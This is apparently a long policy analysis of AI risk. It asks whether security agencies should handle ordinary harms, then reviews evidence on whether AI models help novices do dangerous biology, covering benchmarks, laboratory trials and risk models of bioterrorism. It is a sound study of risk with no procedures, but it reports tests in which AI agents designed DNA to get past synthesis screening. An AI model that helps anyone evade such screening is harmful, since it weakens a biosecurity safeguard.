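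Explosives and chemical weapons fit the usual method of analysis well because an analyst can name an attacker, find the bottleneck and measure uplift. Influence operations fit less well, because they work through many small effects on many people and often have no single event to prevent. Surveillance fits even less well, since the actor may be the analyst's own government, and a security service that wants surveillance tools is not the right body to decide whether they are dangerous. By 2023, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*, US police had run nearly a million searches with Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool built on billions of images taken from the internet.

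### The case for leaving ordinary harms to ordinary law

Defenders of the line can accept that ordinary harms are serious and still argue that other institutions already deal with them. Stealing money with a cloned voice is fraud, planting a bomb is a crime however the bomber planned it, and a family that blames a product for a death can sue the manufacturer.

These institutions can also act on a large scale. In August 2026, 52 attorneys general announced a settlement with Meta over alleged harm to teenagers from social media. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, limit teenagers' use of its platforms and accept an independent auditor (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). No security agency has taken action on nearly this scale against an AI company.

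A deeper reason to treat catastrophes separately is that courts learn from repeated cases. The first case shows what went wrong, later cases settle who is responsible, and the prospect of paying damages makes companies more careful. This process is slow and each lesson comes after someone has been hurt, but it does improve things. It would work terribly for engineered epidemics, because the first case could kill millions and no company could pay for the damage. That kind of danger needs an agency that acts before anyone is hurt.

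Making security agencies responsible for ordinary harms as well would create new dangers. These agencies work largely in secret, and people who disagree with their judgements often can't see the evidence. The agencies would need access to enormous numbers of private conversations to find the harmful ones. Whoever controls an agency could also decide which opinions count as harmful, so one government could use these powers against hate speech and another against "woke" chatbots.

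Even legislatures, which work in public, find this difficult. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws were broad enough to discourage parody and satire, as Curl and Rozenshtein describe. An agency that made similar rules behind closed doors would be corrected less often. The Associated Press has reported that staff at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics already worry that this could politicise findings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the temptation to influence findings about political speech would be far greater.

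Defenders of the line also point out that people who can judge whether a model helps with virology usually have no special knowledge of suicide prevention or discriminatory hiring. A centre with $10 million a year could not hire good teams for everything. Brookings argued that the US institute should assess "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety.

### What existing law reaches and misses

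This reply works best for sexual deepfakes. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all US states prohibit them when the person shown has not consented, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them when notified. Within weeks of the Grok episode, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and X restricted the feature. But removal comes after the picture has spread, and if someone made it on a home computer with an open-weight model, there may be no company that can stop them from making another.

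Self-harm is a harder case because families who sue have to show that the chatbot, and not the illness that led the person to confide in it, caused the death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Settlements compensate families but leave other companies unsure what the law requires of them.

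Lawsuits are also slow. When Meta settled, claims against social media companies had been building since 2022. Chatbots change much faster, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the version Alice Carrier used by the time her mother sued.

The laws against fraud are adequate, but the police often can't enforce them because they can't find the culprit, who may be in another country. That is a reasonable argument for the UK's criminal misuse team, whose researchers can study how offenders use AI without deciding what anyone may say.

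Biased decisions are easy to miss. A person whose job application a computer rejects may never learn that the system treats similar people unfairly, and can't sue over a harm they don't know about. Legislators also have to choose what fairness means, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which can't be satisfied together. The law has similar gaps on surveillance. Massachusetts is one of the few states that restrict police use of facial recognition, so in much of the United States the practice is intrusive but lawful.

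These gaps weaken the claim that ordinary law covers the other harms, but few of them require a security agency. Discrimination is a job for a regulator that can inspect hiring systems, and police surveillance is one for judges and legislators who can refuse to allow it. The UK government's explanation for dropping bias from the institute's work is therefore sound in principle, provided that another part of the government does that work. A programme that funds technical solutions, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, cannot fill that role alone because it has no power to order a company to stop discriminating.

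### When small harms become a security threat

A large total doesn't by itself turn an ordinary harm into a security threat. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, but governments don't ask intelligence services to prevent them, because drivers don't coordinate their crashes or change tactics when policing improves.

Thousands of unconnected frauds are a problem for the police, but when a state runs them, they are a problem for security services too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. US officials say wages from such jobs help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes, which include the kind of weapon that tests of dangerous AI capabilities cover. Each false job application is a petty deception, though, and none of those tests would flag a model for polishing a CV.

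Small harms can also leave a country less able to handle a crisis. CNAS warns that AI could make catastrophes more likely and more severe by degrading public information. Fake health warnings during an epidemic could send people to the wrong hospitals or persuade them to ignore real advice. Fakes also make true reports easier to dismiss, an effect Curl and Rozenshtein call the "liar's dividend". A single fabricated video is rarely a matter for a security agency, but thousands released during an outbreak would be, even if the model that made them had no capability in biology.

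Security analysts could watch for these cases without judging individual posts. They would ask whether a hostile group is directing the activity and whether it is growing faster than the police, courts or health services can handle. Answering the first question is familiar intelligence work, but the second requires figures from organizations that rarely report to security agencies, such as banks and hospitals. Neither government specified in its 2025 announcement how much fraud or fabricated content would turn an ordinary crime problem into a security problem.

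## Whether AI helps non-experts do dangerous biology

Much of the disagreement between these views is over the factual question of whether someone without training gets further towards a biological weapon with a chatbot than with a search engine. Nobody can test this directly without helping people make a weapon. Researchers have instead tested parts of the work, from answering exam questions to growing a harmless virus in a laboratory. So far, AI has helped most in the tests that are least like laboratory work.

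### Question tests

The best-known *benchmark*, or standard set of test questions, in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on it, while expert virologists scored about 22%. According to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94% of the experts, even in their own specialties. Newer models score higher, with Anthropic reporting 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

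The VCT is harder to dismiss than an ordinary biology exam because it covers practical problems, such as why an experiment has failed. But its questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, the test therefore measures knowledge useful in dangerous work, not the ability to do that work from start to finish. That report's score for an AI model called Beam leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that include pictures, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's score.

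A virologist who scores 22% on these questions can still grow viruses, because in a laboratory they can repeat the experiment, look up a method or ask a colleague. The model also has an advantage it would lose with a real beginner, because experts wrote the questions and described each problem in the right technical terms. Hong and colleagues note that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The result for o3 suggests it could advise someone who describes a problem as well as a virologist would, which few novices can.

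Other tests have AI agents do the work instead of answering questions about it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA and trying to get DNA designs past the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In three follow-up experiments, a robot ran scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high model and assembled the intended DNA. That step required no manual skill, but someone had to own the robot and set it up.

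A model can beat the median expert and still be unreliable. In a separate screening test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could make designs that would assemble correctly or designs that got past the screening, but could not reliably make designs that did both.

Zhang and colleagues' trial added a human user to tests of this kind. Their novices had a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Participants worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, but did worse than the models alone. The novices apparently didn't make full use of what the models could provide.

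### Written plans

The first trials of written attack plans, by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, found no statistically significant gain from AI. RAND compared 15 small teams, some with AI and some with only the internet, and the difference between their plans was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64), according to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of past trials. In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and RAND's teams lost time to refusals.

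Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found a larger effect. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans from the group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans from the group with only the internet, and plans from the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Gupta and colleagues classify these results as descriptive ratios, without a statistical test.

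Anthropic had been using a fivefold improvement as a sign of seriously increased risk, but critics disputed that threshold. One problem is that the internet-only group scored about 25%, so a group with perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the threshold. Opus 4 fell short of it, but Anthropic did not take this as proof of safety and released the model with stronger protections.

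The ratio between two plans' scores is also a poor guide to danger. Suppose a plan works only if it gets ten things right. A plan that gets seven right scores more than twice as high as one that gets three right, but both would fail.

Anthropic dealt with this in its 2026 trial of Mythos Preview by counting fatal errors. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write complete instructions for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each set for 18 mistakes, any of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Anthropic reports that their instructions were significantly better than those of the six people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete set of instructions, and the best attempt contained two fatal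 errors.

Each group had only about ten people, so one or two weak participants could change the average a lot. This may explain why people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors, while those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in an earlier round. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours, so the older model probably wasn't better.

The trial also included five runs in which Mythos Preview worked without a human. These runs averaged 4.0 fatal errors, about the same as the biologists who used it.

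In a second exercise, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts noticed that the model "helps most where the user knows least". One warned that this may be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

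None of these biologists were novices, so the trials of Mythos Preview are evidence about what a trained person gains from the model. Anthropic's later crop-disease exercises with Mythos 5 and 5.1 also used biologists.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

Graders can be wrong about whether instructions would work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond grading by testing in a laboratory whether non-experts could write feasible instructions for recreating a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that access to AI multiplied the odds of success by 4.7, compared with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described success as "almost five times more likely".

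The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a hypothetical 20% of non-experts succeed with only the internet, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.175, or a 54% chance of success. Non-experts with AI would therefore be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times.

The gap between the two measures depends on the success rate without AI. If only 1% succeeded without AI, about 4.5% would succeed with it, and "almost five times" would be roughly right. If half succeeded without AI, about 82% would succeed with it, a much smaller ratio but a bigger gain in the number of people who could do the task. A reader who knows only the 4.7 can't tell which case applies.

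Whatever the baseline, this is stronger evidence that AI helps non-experts than a question test would be, since people without training had to produce instructions that would work, though someone would still have to carry them out. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to AI. That alone doesn't show how much of their success was due to AI.

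The models AISI tested beat its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but struggled to design complete plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use as tools, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The same weakness also appears in laboratory work. AISI's October 2026 biology evaluation, described in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), tested whether agents can re-create specialised AI tools when their developers have published only part of the design. The result matters to anyone who hopes to control such tools by keeping them private, but the test does not measure how much AI helps novices.

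### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Two earlier laboratory studies were too small to be conclusive. Gupta and colleagues list an Anthropic trial with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift. In the other, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology tried to get common bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Half had the internet and an AI model, and the rest had only the internet. The group with AI tended to do better, but with five people in each group, the difference could easily have been luck.

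Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. None of the participants had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

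For each of five tasks, the researchers gave the participants a goal but no method. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and pick them from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

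The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
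| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference, and every interval in the table includes 1. But the intervals are wide. For the three core tasks together, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying them by 2.6.

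The work was so hard that few participants succeeded, which made the trial less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, though better evidence against a very large one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws roughly this conclusion, expressing some confidence that there was no large effect.

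### Signs of a smaller effect

The clearest gain was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a difference that is statistically significant taken alone (p = 0.025). However, the researchers ran several such comparisons without adjusting for how many they ran, and leaving out people who stopped attending can distort a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

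More than half of the novices without AI also managed to grow cells, so the skill barrier for this task was lower than the researchers had expected. Growing cells is supposed to be a good example of tacit knowledge, because it depends on clean technique and on seeing when cells look unhealthy.

AI also helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it fairly reflects the direction of most of the evidence.

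Participants didn't find the AI models especially impressive. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because watching someone do a task can show things that text can't. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The AI group did worse than the internet group at only one task, assembling DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which is done on a computer and requires no manual skill. Nearly everyone appeared to have managed this, since 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the obvious explanation.

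Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and found a different explanation. Many participants had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not have worked, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

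The AI models were partly responsible, because they often gave wrong advice about which pieces to use. According to Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers therefore expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

This weakens the sceptics' best piece of evidence. If novices failed because of bad advice, better models should fix part of the problem, but better advice wouldn't directly fix poor manual skill. Skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices failed anyway. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case their 41% success rate is too optimistic for novices in general. And a better answer to an old question doesn't prove that the novice who asked it would have understood and used it.

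### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing numbers that measure different things. Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is a ratio of correct answers, Anthropic's 2.53 is a ratio of marks, AISI's 4.7 is a ratio of odds, and Hong and colleagues' 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. The same result can look quite different on different scales. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells as novices without it, but their odds of success were 1.8 times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

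Some difference remains after allowing for this. A model can supply most of a written plan, and a person who understands little of it can still hand it in. In a laboratory, the person has to turn each sentence into an action, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Even if a model explains perfectly how to keep cells free of contamination, a novice might still contaminate them by touching the wrong surface.

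How well people use the models seems to matter too, though researchers don't yet know which habits help. People in Hong and colleagues' AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 40% never uploaded a picture, even though interpreting pictures is one of the skills the VCT tests. But those who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The four hours of initial training may not have been enough, or the models of the time may not have been able to help much more. More capable models could make user skill less important by prompting users for the right information. Novices would then do better even if they learned nothing new about using AI.

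Eight weeks is also a short time to learn laboratory work. People with AI had got further through most of the tasks when the trial stopped, and some might have finished with more time. The internet group might equally have caught up. In that case, AI would have saved time without changing what novices can eventually do, which would matter less to a patient attacker.

The models in the trial are now old. Participants began with the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI models such as o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended in August 2025. The results came out in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview followed in April, and Mythos 5 and 5.1 later in the year. The main laboratory result is therefore weak evidence about the models now on sale, and evidence from question tests and written plans suggests that those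 models would help more than the ones in the trial.

### Harmless stand-ins

Every responsible trial uses a harmless task in place of a dangerous one, and it isn't obvious whether this makes the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and designed them so that the products of one did not feed into the next. In these respects the trial was much easier than a real attack, in which the attacker would have to obtain dangerous material without attracting attention, find somewhere to work, avoid infection and combine all the steps.

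In other ways the trial was harder than a real attack would be. Participants couldn't email a supplier, post a question on a forum, study at home, pay someone to do a step for them, or switch from a difficult method to an easier one. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If so, a trial built around a demanding procedure could make novices look less dangerous than they are.

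Both groups worked under the same conditions, but comparing them cancels out these differences only if AI improved performance by the same factor on the harmless task and the dangerous one, which may not be the case. A model may have learned less about a dangerous virus because fewer people write openly about how to handle it, or because its developer removed such material from its training. It may also help more with the parts that the trial left out, such as planning and choosing a method.

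### Why failing a test tells us more than passing it

A model that fails an easy virology test lacks knowledge that a novice attacker would need, but a model that passes may still lack everything else needed to help that attacker.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could guide a novice to a weapon. Suppose also that 95% of models with that ability would pass a virology test, as would 60% of models without it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 11%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 61%. As models improve in general, more of those without the ability will pass. Once 95% of them do, a pass leaves the chance at 50%, and only 5% of models fail.

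Biology tests are close to this point. For its Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic omitted any biological and chemical tests on which Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the top of the scale. Anthropic treats a VCT score above the expert average as notable, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview score far above that average.

Critics can fairly object that if analysts treat a model's failure as reassuring and a pass as inconclusive, no result will ever count as proof of danger. The solution is to use tests that a harmless model would be unlikely to pass. Counting fatal errors in a full set of instructions does this better than counting correct answers, and watching a novice follow the instructions would be better still.

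Even a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. It might have failed because it refused to answer, lacked a search tool or was given a poor prompt, and an attacker might overcome any of these. Hong and colleagues' null result is less reassuring than a model's failure on an easy test, because their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and would probably have found no effect even if the doubling were real.

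### The trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign novices to use either the latest model with its safeguards removed or the internet without any AI. They would have many months to produce a working virus, and would have to plan the project, find the materials and recover from mistakes. Researchers would measure progress at each stage separately, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends. A group of trained biologists would attempt the same project to show how hard it is for experts.

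Such a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate, if 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. In total, that is more than four times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited, and the project would last much longer.

Nobody should run this trial with a dangerous virus. It would expose hundreds of beginners to infection, and an escape could start an epidemic. If the model worked well, many participants would also have made a pathogen, and the trial's records would show which advice helped them most. Researchers could screen participants, but screening can't guarantee that none of them would ever misuse what they learned.

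Using a harmless virus removes the risk of infection, but a trial can still teach participants some of a weapon-maker's skills. The more closely the virus matches a dangerous one, the better the evidence and the more of those skills participants learn. Hong and colleagues limited this danger by keeping the tasks separate, so they could not show whether a novice can combine them. Any safe trial will have to give up some realism in the same way, so specialists would still disagree about the last few steps even after a very good one.

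The more practical plan is to repeat a safe trial often. If a laboratory kept the same tasks and recruitment methods and ran a new AI group whenever a much better model appeared, analysts could at least see whether novices were improving, and how quickly. Researchers could first replay the questions from earlier trials to each new model, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, and run the expensive laboratory trial only for models whose advice had clearly improved. By that standard, the 2025 trial is already due to be repeated with current models.

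## From test results to the likelihood of an attack

Even a perfect uplift trial would measure only how often novices succeed when given a laboratory and a goal. A government worried about an epidemic also needs to know how many people would try to start one, how many would get past the other obstacles, and how many people would die if one succeeded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model's capabilities as a source of risk rather than a risk in themselves, because the harm also depends on what attackers do and how well defended their targets are. Two models with the same virology score could pose very different risks if anyone can use one and only vetted laboratories can use the other.

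### The basic calculation

The usual way to estimate risk from capabilities is to multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance that an attempt completes every step. This gives the expected number of successful attacks. Multiplying that by the casualties from a successful attack gives the expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for both cyber and biological attacks.

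Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten attempts at a biological attack in a decade, and each attacker has to complete five steps with a 30% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Ten attempts therefore give about 0.024 expected successes per decade, or about one every 400 years. If a success would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is about 240 deaths per decade.

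Suppose AI raises the chance of success at one step to 60%. Expected successes and expected deaths both double, with expected successes rising to about 0.049. If AI also makes the project look more feasible, so that 20 people try instead of 10, expected successes double again to about 0.097.

### When the steps are not independent

The example assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. That is rarely true of people, since someone who is good at the first laboratory task will probably be good at the second.

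Suppose one of the ten attackers is skilled and has a 75% chance at every step, while the other nine have a 25% chance. The average at each step is still 30%, but expected successes per decade rise tenfold, to about 0.25. Nearly all of that comes from the skilled attacker. If AI doubled the other nine attackers' chances at one step, the total would rise by less than 4%. If AI raised their chances to 75% at every step, the total would rise to about 2.4.

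Analysts can account for links between the steps of an attack by estimating the chance of each step among attackers who have already completed the earlier ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a cyber risk model built from expert estimates of this kind. Such estimates are hard to make because people tend to picture the average attacker at every step, when most average attackers would have dropped out by then. Forecasters call one version of this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone can make almost anything look impossible by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

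Alternative routes also raise the odds that an attack succeeds. If an attacker can try three independent routes through a step, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. Anterola and colleagues point out that treating such a step as a single obstacle makes an attack look harder than it is.

### GovAI's lone-wolf estimate

To use the formula, somebody has to turn test results into probabilities. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers in cybersecurity have shown experts the hardest tasks a model can solve and asked them how likely attackers using that model would be to complete a particular step.

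*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research organisation GovAI, is the most detailed public attempt to link AI test results to the likelihood of a biological attack. It considers a single scenario in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, make and release a virus that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. This leaves out state programmes, anthrax and groups as large as Aum Shinrikyo, so the total biological risk could be higher.

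Righetti multiplies six factors and estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. In the table, the figures after "rising to" are for a hypothetical future AI system that passes two tests. In a trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

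| Factor | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a working laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles | About 67% | 26% to 33% | 26% to 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3, unchanged | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

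The other two factors are the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%, and the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million. Righetti based the estimates on education statistics, past terrorist plots, natural epidemics, interviews and a survey. Because every factor is uncertain, Righetti gave each a range and ran 100,000 simulations that drew values from those ranges.

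Without the hypothetical AI system, the central estimate is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Expected deaths are about 2,000 a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000. With the system and no new safeguards, the chance rises to about 1% a year (0.15% to 13%) and expected deaths rise to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). If AI also helped identify viruses likely to cause a pandemic, expected deaths would reach about 50,000.

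The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try. Based on the table's central figures, biologists with doctorates account for more than two-thirds of the risk without the AI system, but only about a fifth with it. Analysts who worry about trained scientists and those who worry about novices could therefore both be right, at different levels of AI capability.

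Much of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that more graduates and others would try if they knew AI had improved their chances, rather than from the hypothetical trial. Without that assumption, the table's figures would give a risk about 40% lower in the AI scenario. In a separate calculation, Righetti found that expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only the graduates' laboratory success rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their willingness to try rose to one in a million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

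Six subject experts and five *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, reviewed the work and made their own estimates. One of the experts was Kathleen Vogel, whose research on tacit knowledge is among the sceptics' best evidence. The group's median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1% without the AI system and 0.6% with it, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

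The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before making their estimates, which may have pulled them towards its numbers, so the support may be weaker than it looks. They also disagreed widely with each other, and for some factors their 90% ranges did not overlap. One reviewer worried that the process compounded errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

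In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. That estimate rose to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those rates would amount to chances of about 3% and 14%.

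The survey's best-known finding on safeguards comes from a different scenario from the 1.5% forecast, one in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk in this scenario at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

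Most participants expected that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Read literally, the survey then implied a yearly risk of about 1.5%.

Later forecasters disagreed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people that the institute began after o3's result, in connection with Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey's definition also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different participants. But people asked to imagine an AI system that beats virologists may picture one that is also good at everything else an attacker needs, and o3 was not. A forecast that depends on a test result can go wrong because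 the test is easier to pass than people assumed.

After the forecasters learned that AI had made no real difference to how many novices completed the trial's core tasks, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, nine raised them and 30 kept them the same. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%, only about double the original 0.3% despite the fivefold difference in success, presumably because they expected lack of intent and other obstacles to stop most of the newly capable people.

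The institute's 0.3% and GovAI's 0.15% measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. The institute's figure includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, while GovAI's covers only small groups but counts much smaller epidemics. The sources also overlap, because Righetti used the 2025 survey for some of the inputs and recruited the five superforecasters from its participants.

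### Little data on intent

The number of attempts is the weakest part of all these estimates. Righetti found about two people with science degrees in roughly 30 years who might plausibly have tried to start an epidemic if they could. With so few cases, one more or one fewer would change the rate by half.

Public records may also miss most plots. For ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person, Righetti counted about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists believed the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year, more than 30 times as high. The formula multiplies its other terms by the number of attempts, so an error of that size would make the final estimate wrong by the same factor.

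Anterola and colleagues think the problem is worse in biology than in cyber. Cyber analysts can compare their estimates with thousands of real break-ins and with tests on simulated networks, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks to check an estimate against. Anterola and colleagues therefore declined to put a number on biological risk, although they used much the same method as Righetti. They argue that even careful estimates of each step would still be expert opinion, however many simulations an analyst ran on them.

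### Disagreement and false precision

A median doesn't show how far apart the forecasters are. In the institute's survey of 77 people, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the trial, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so some of the new agreement may be conformity.

Expertise in virology did not make forecasts more accurate. Before the trial, the median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. About 5% did. Virologists know far more about the work, but they may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

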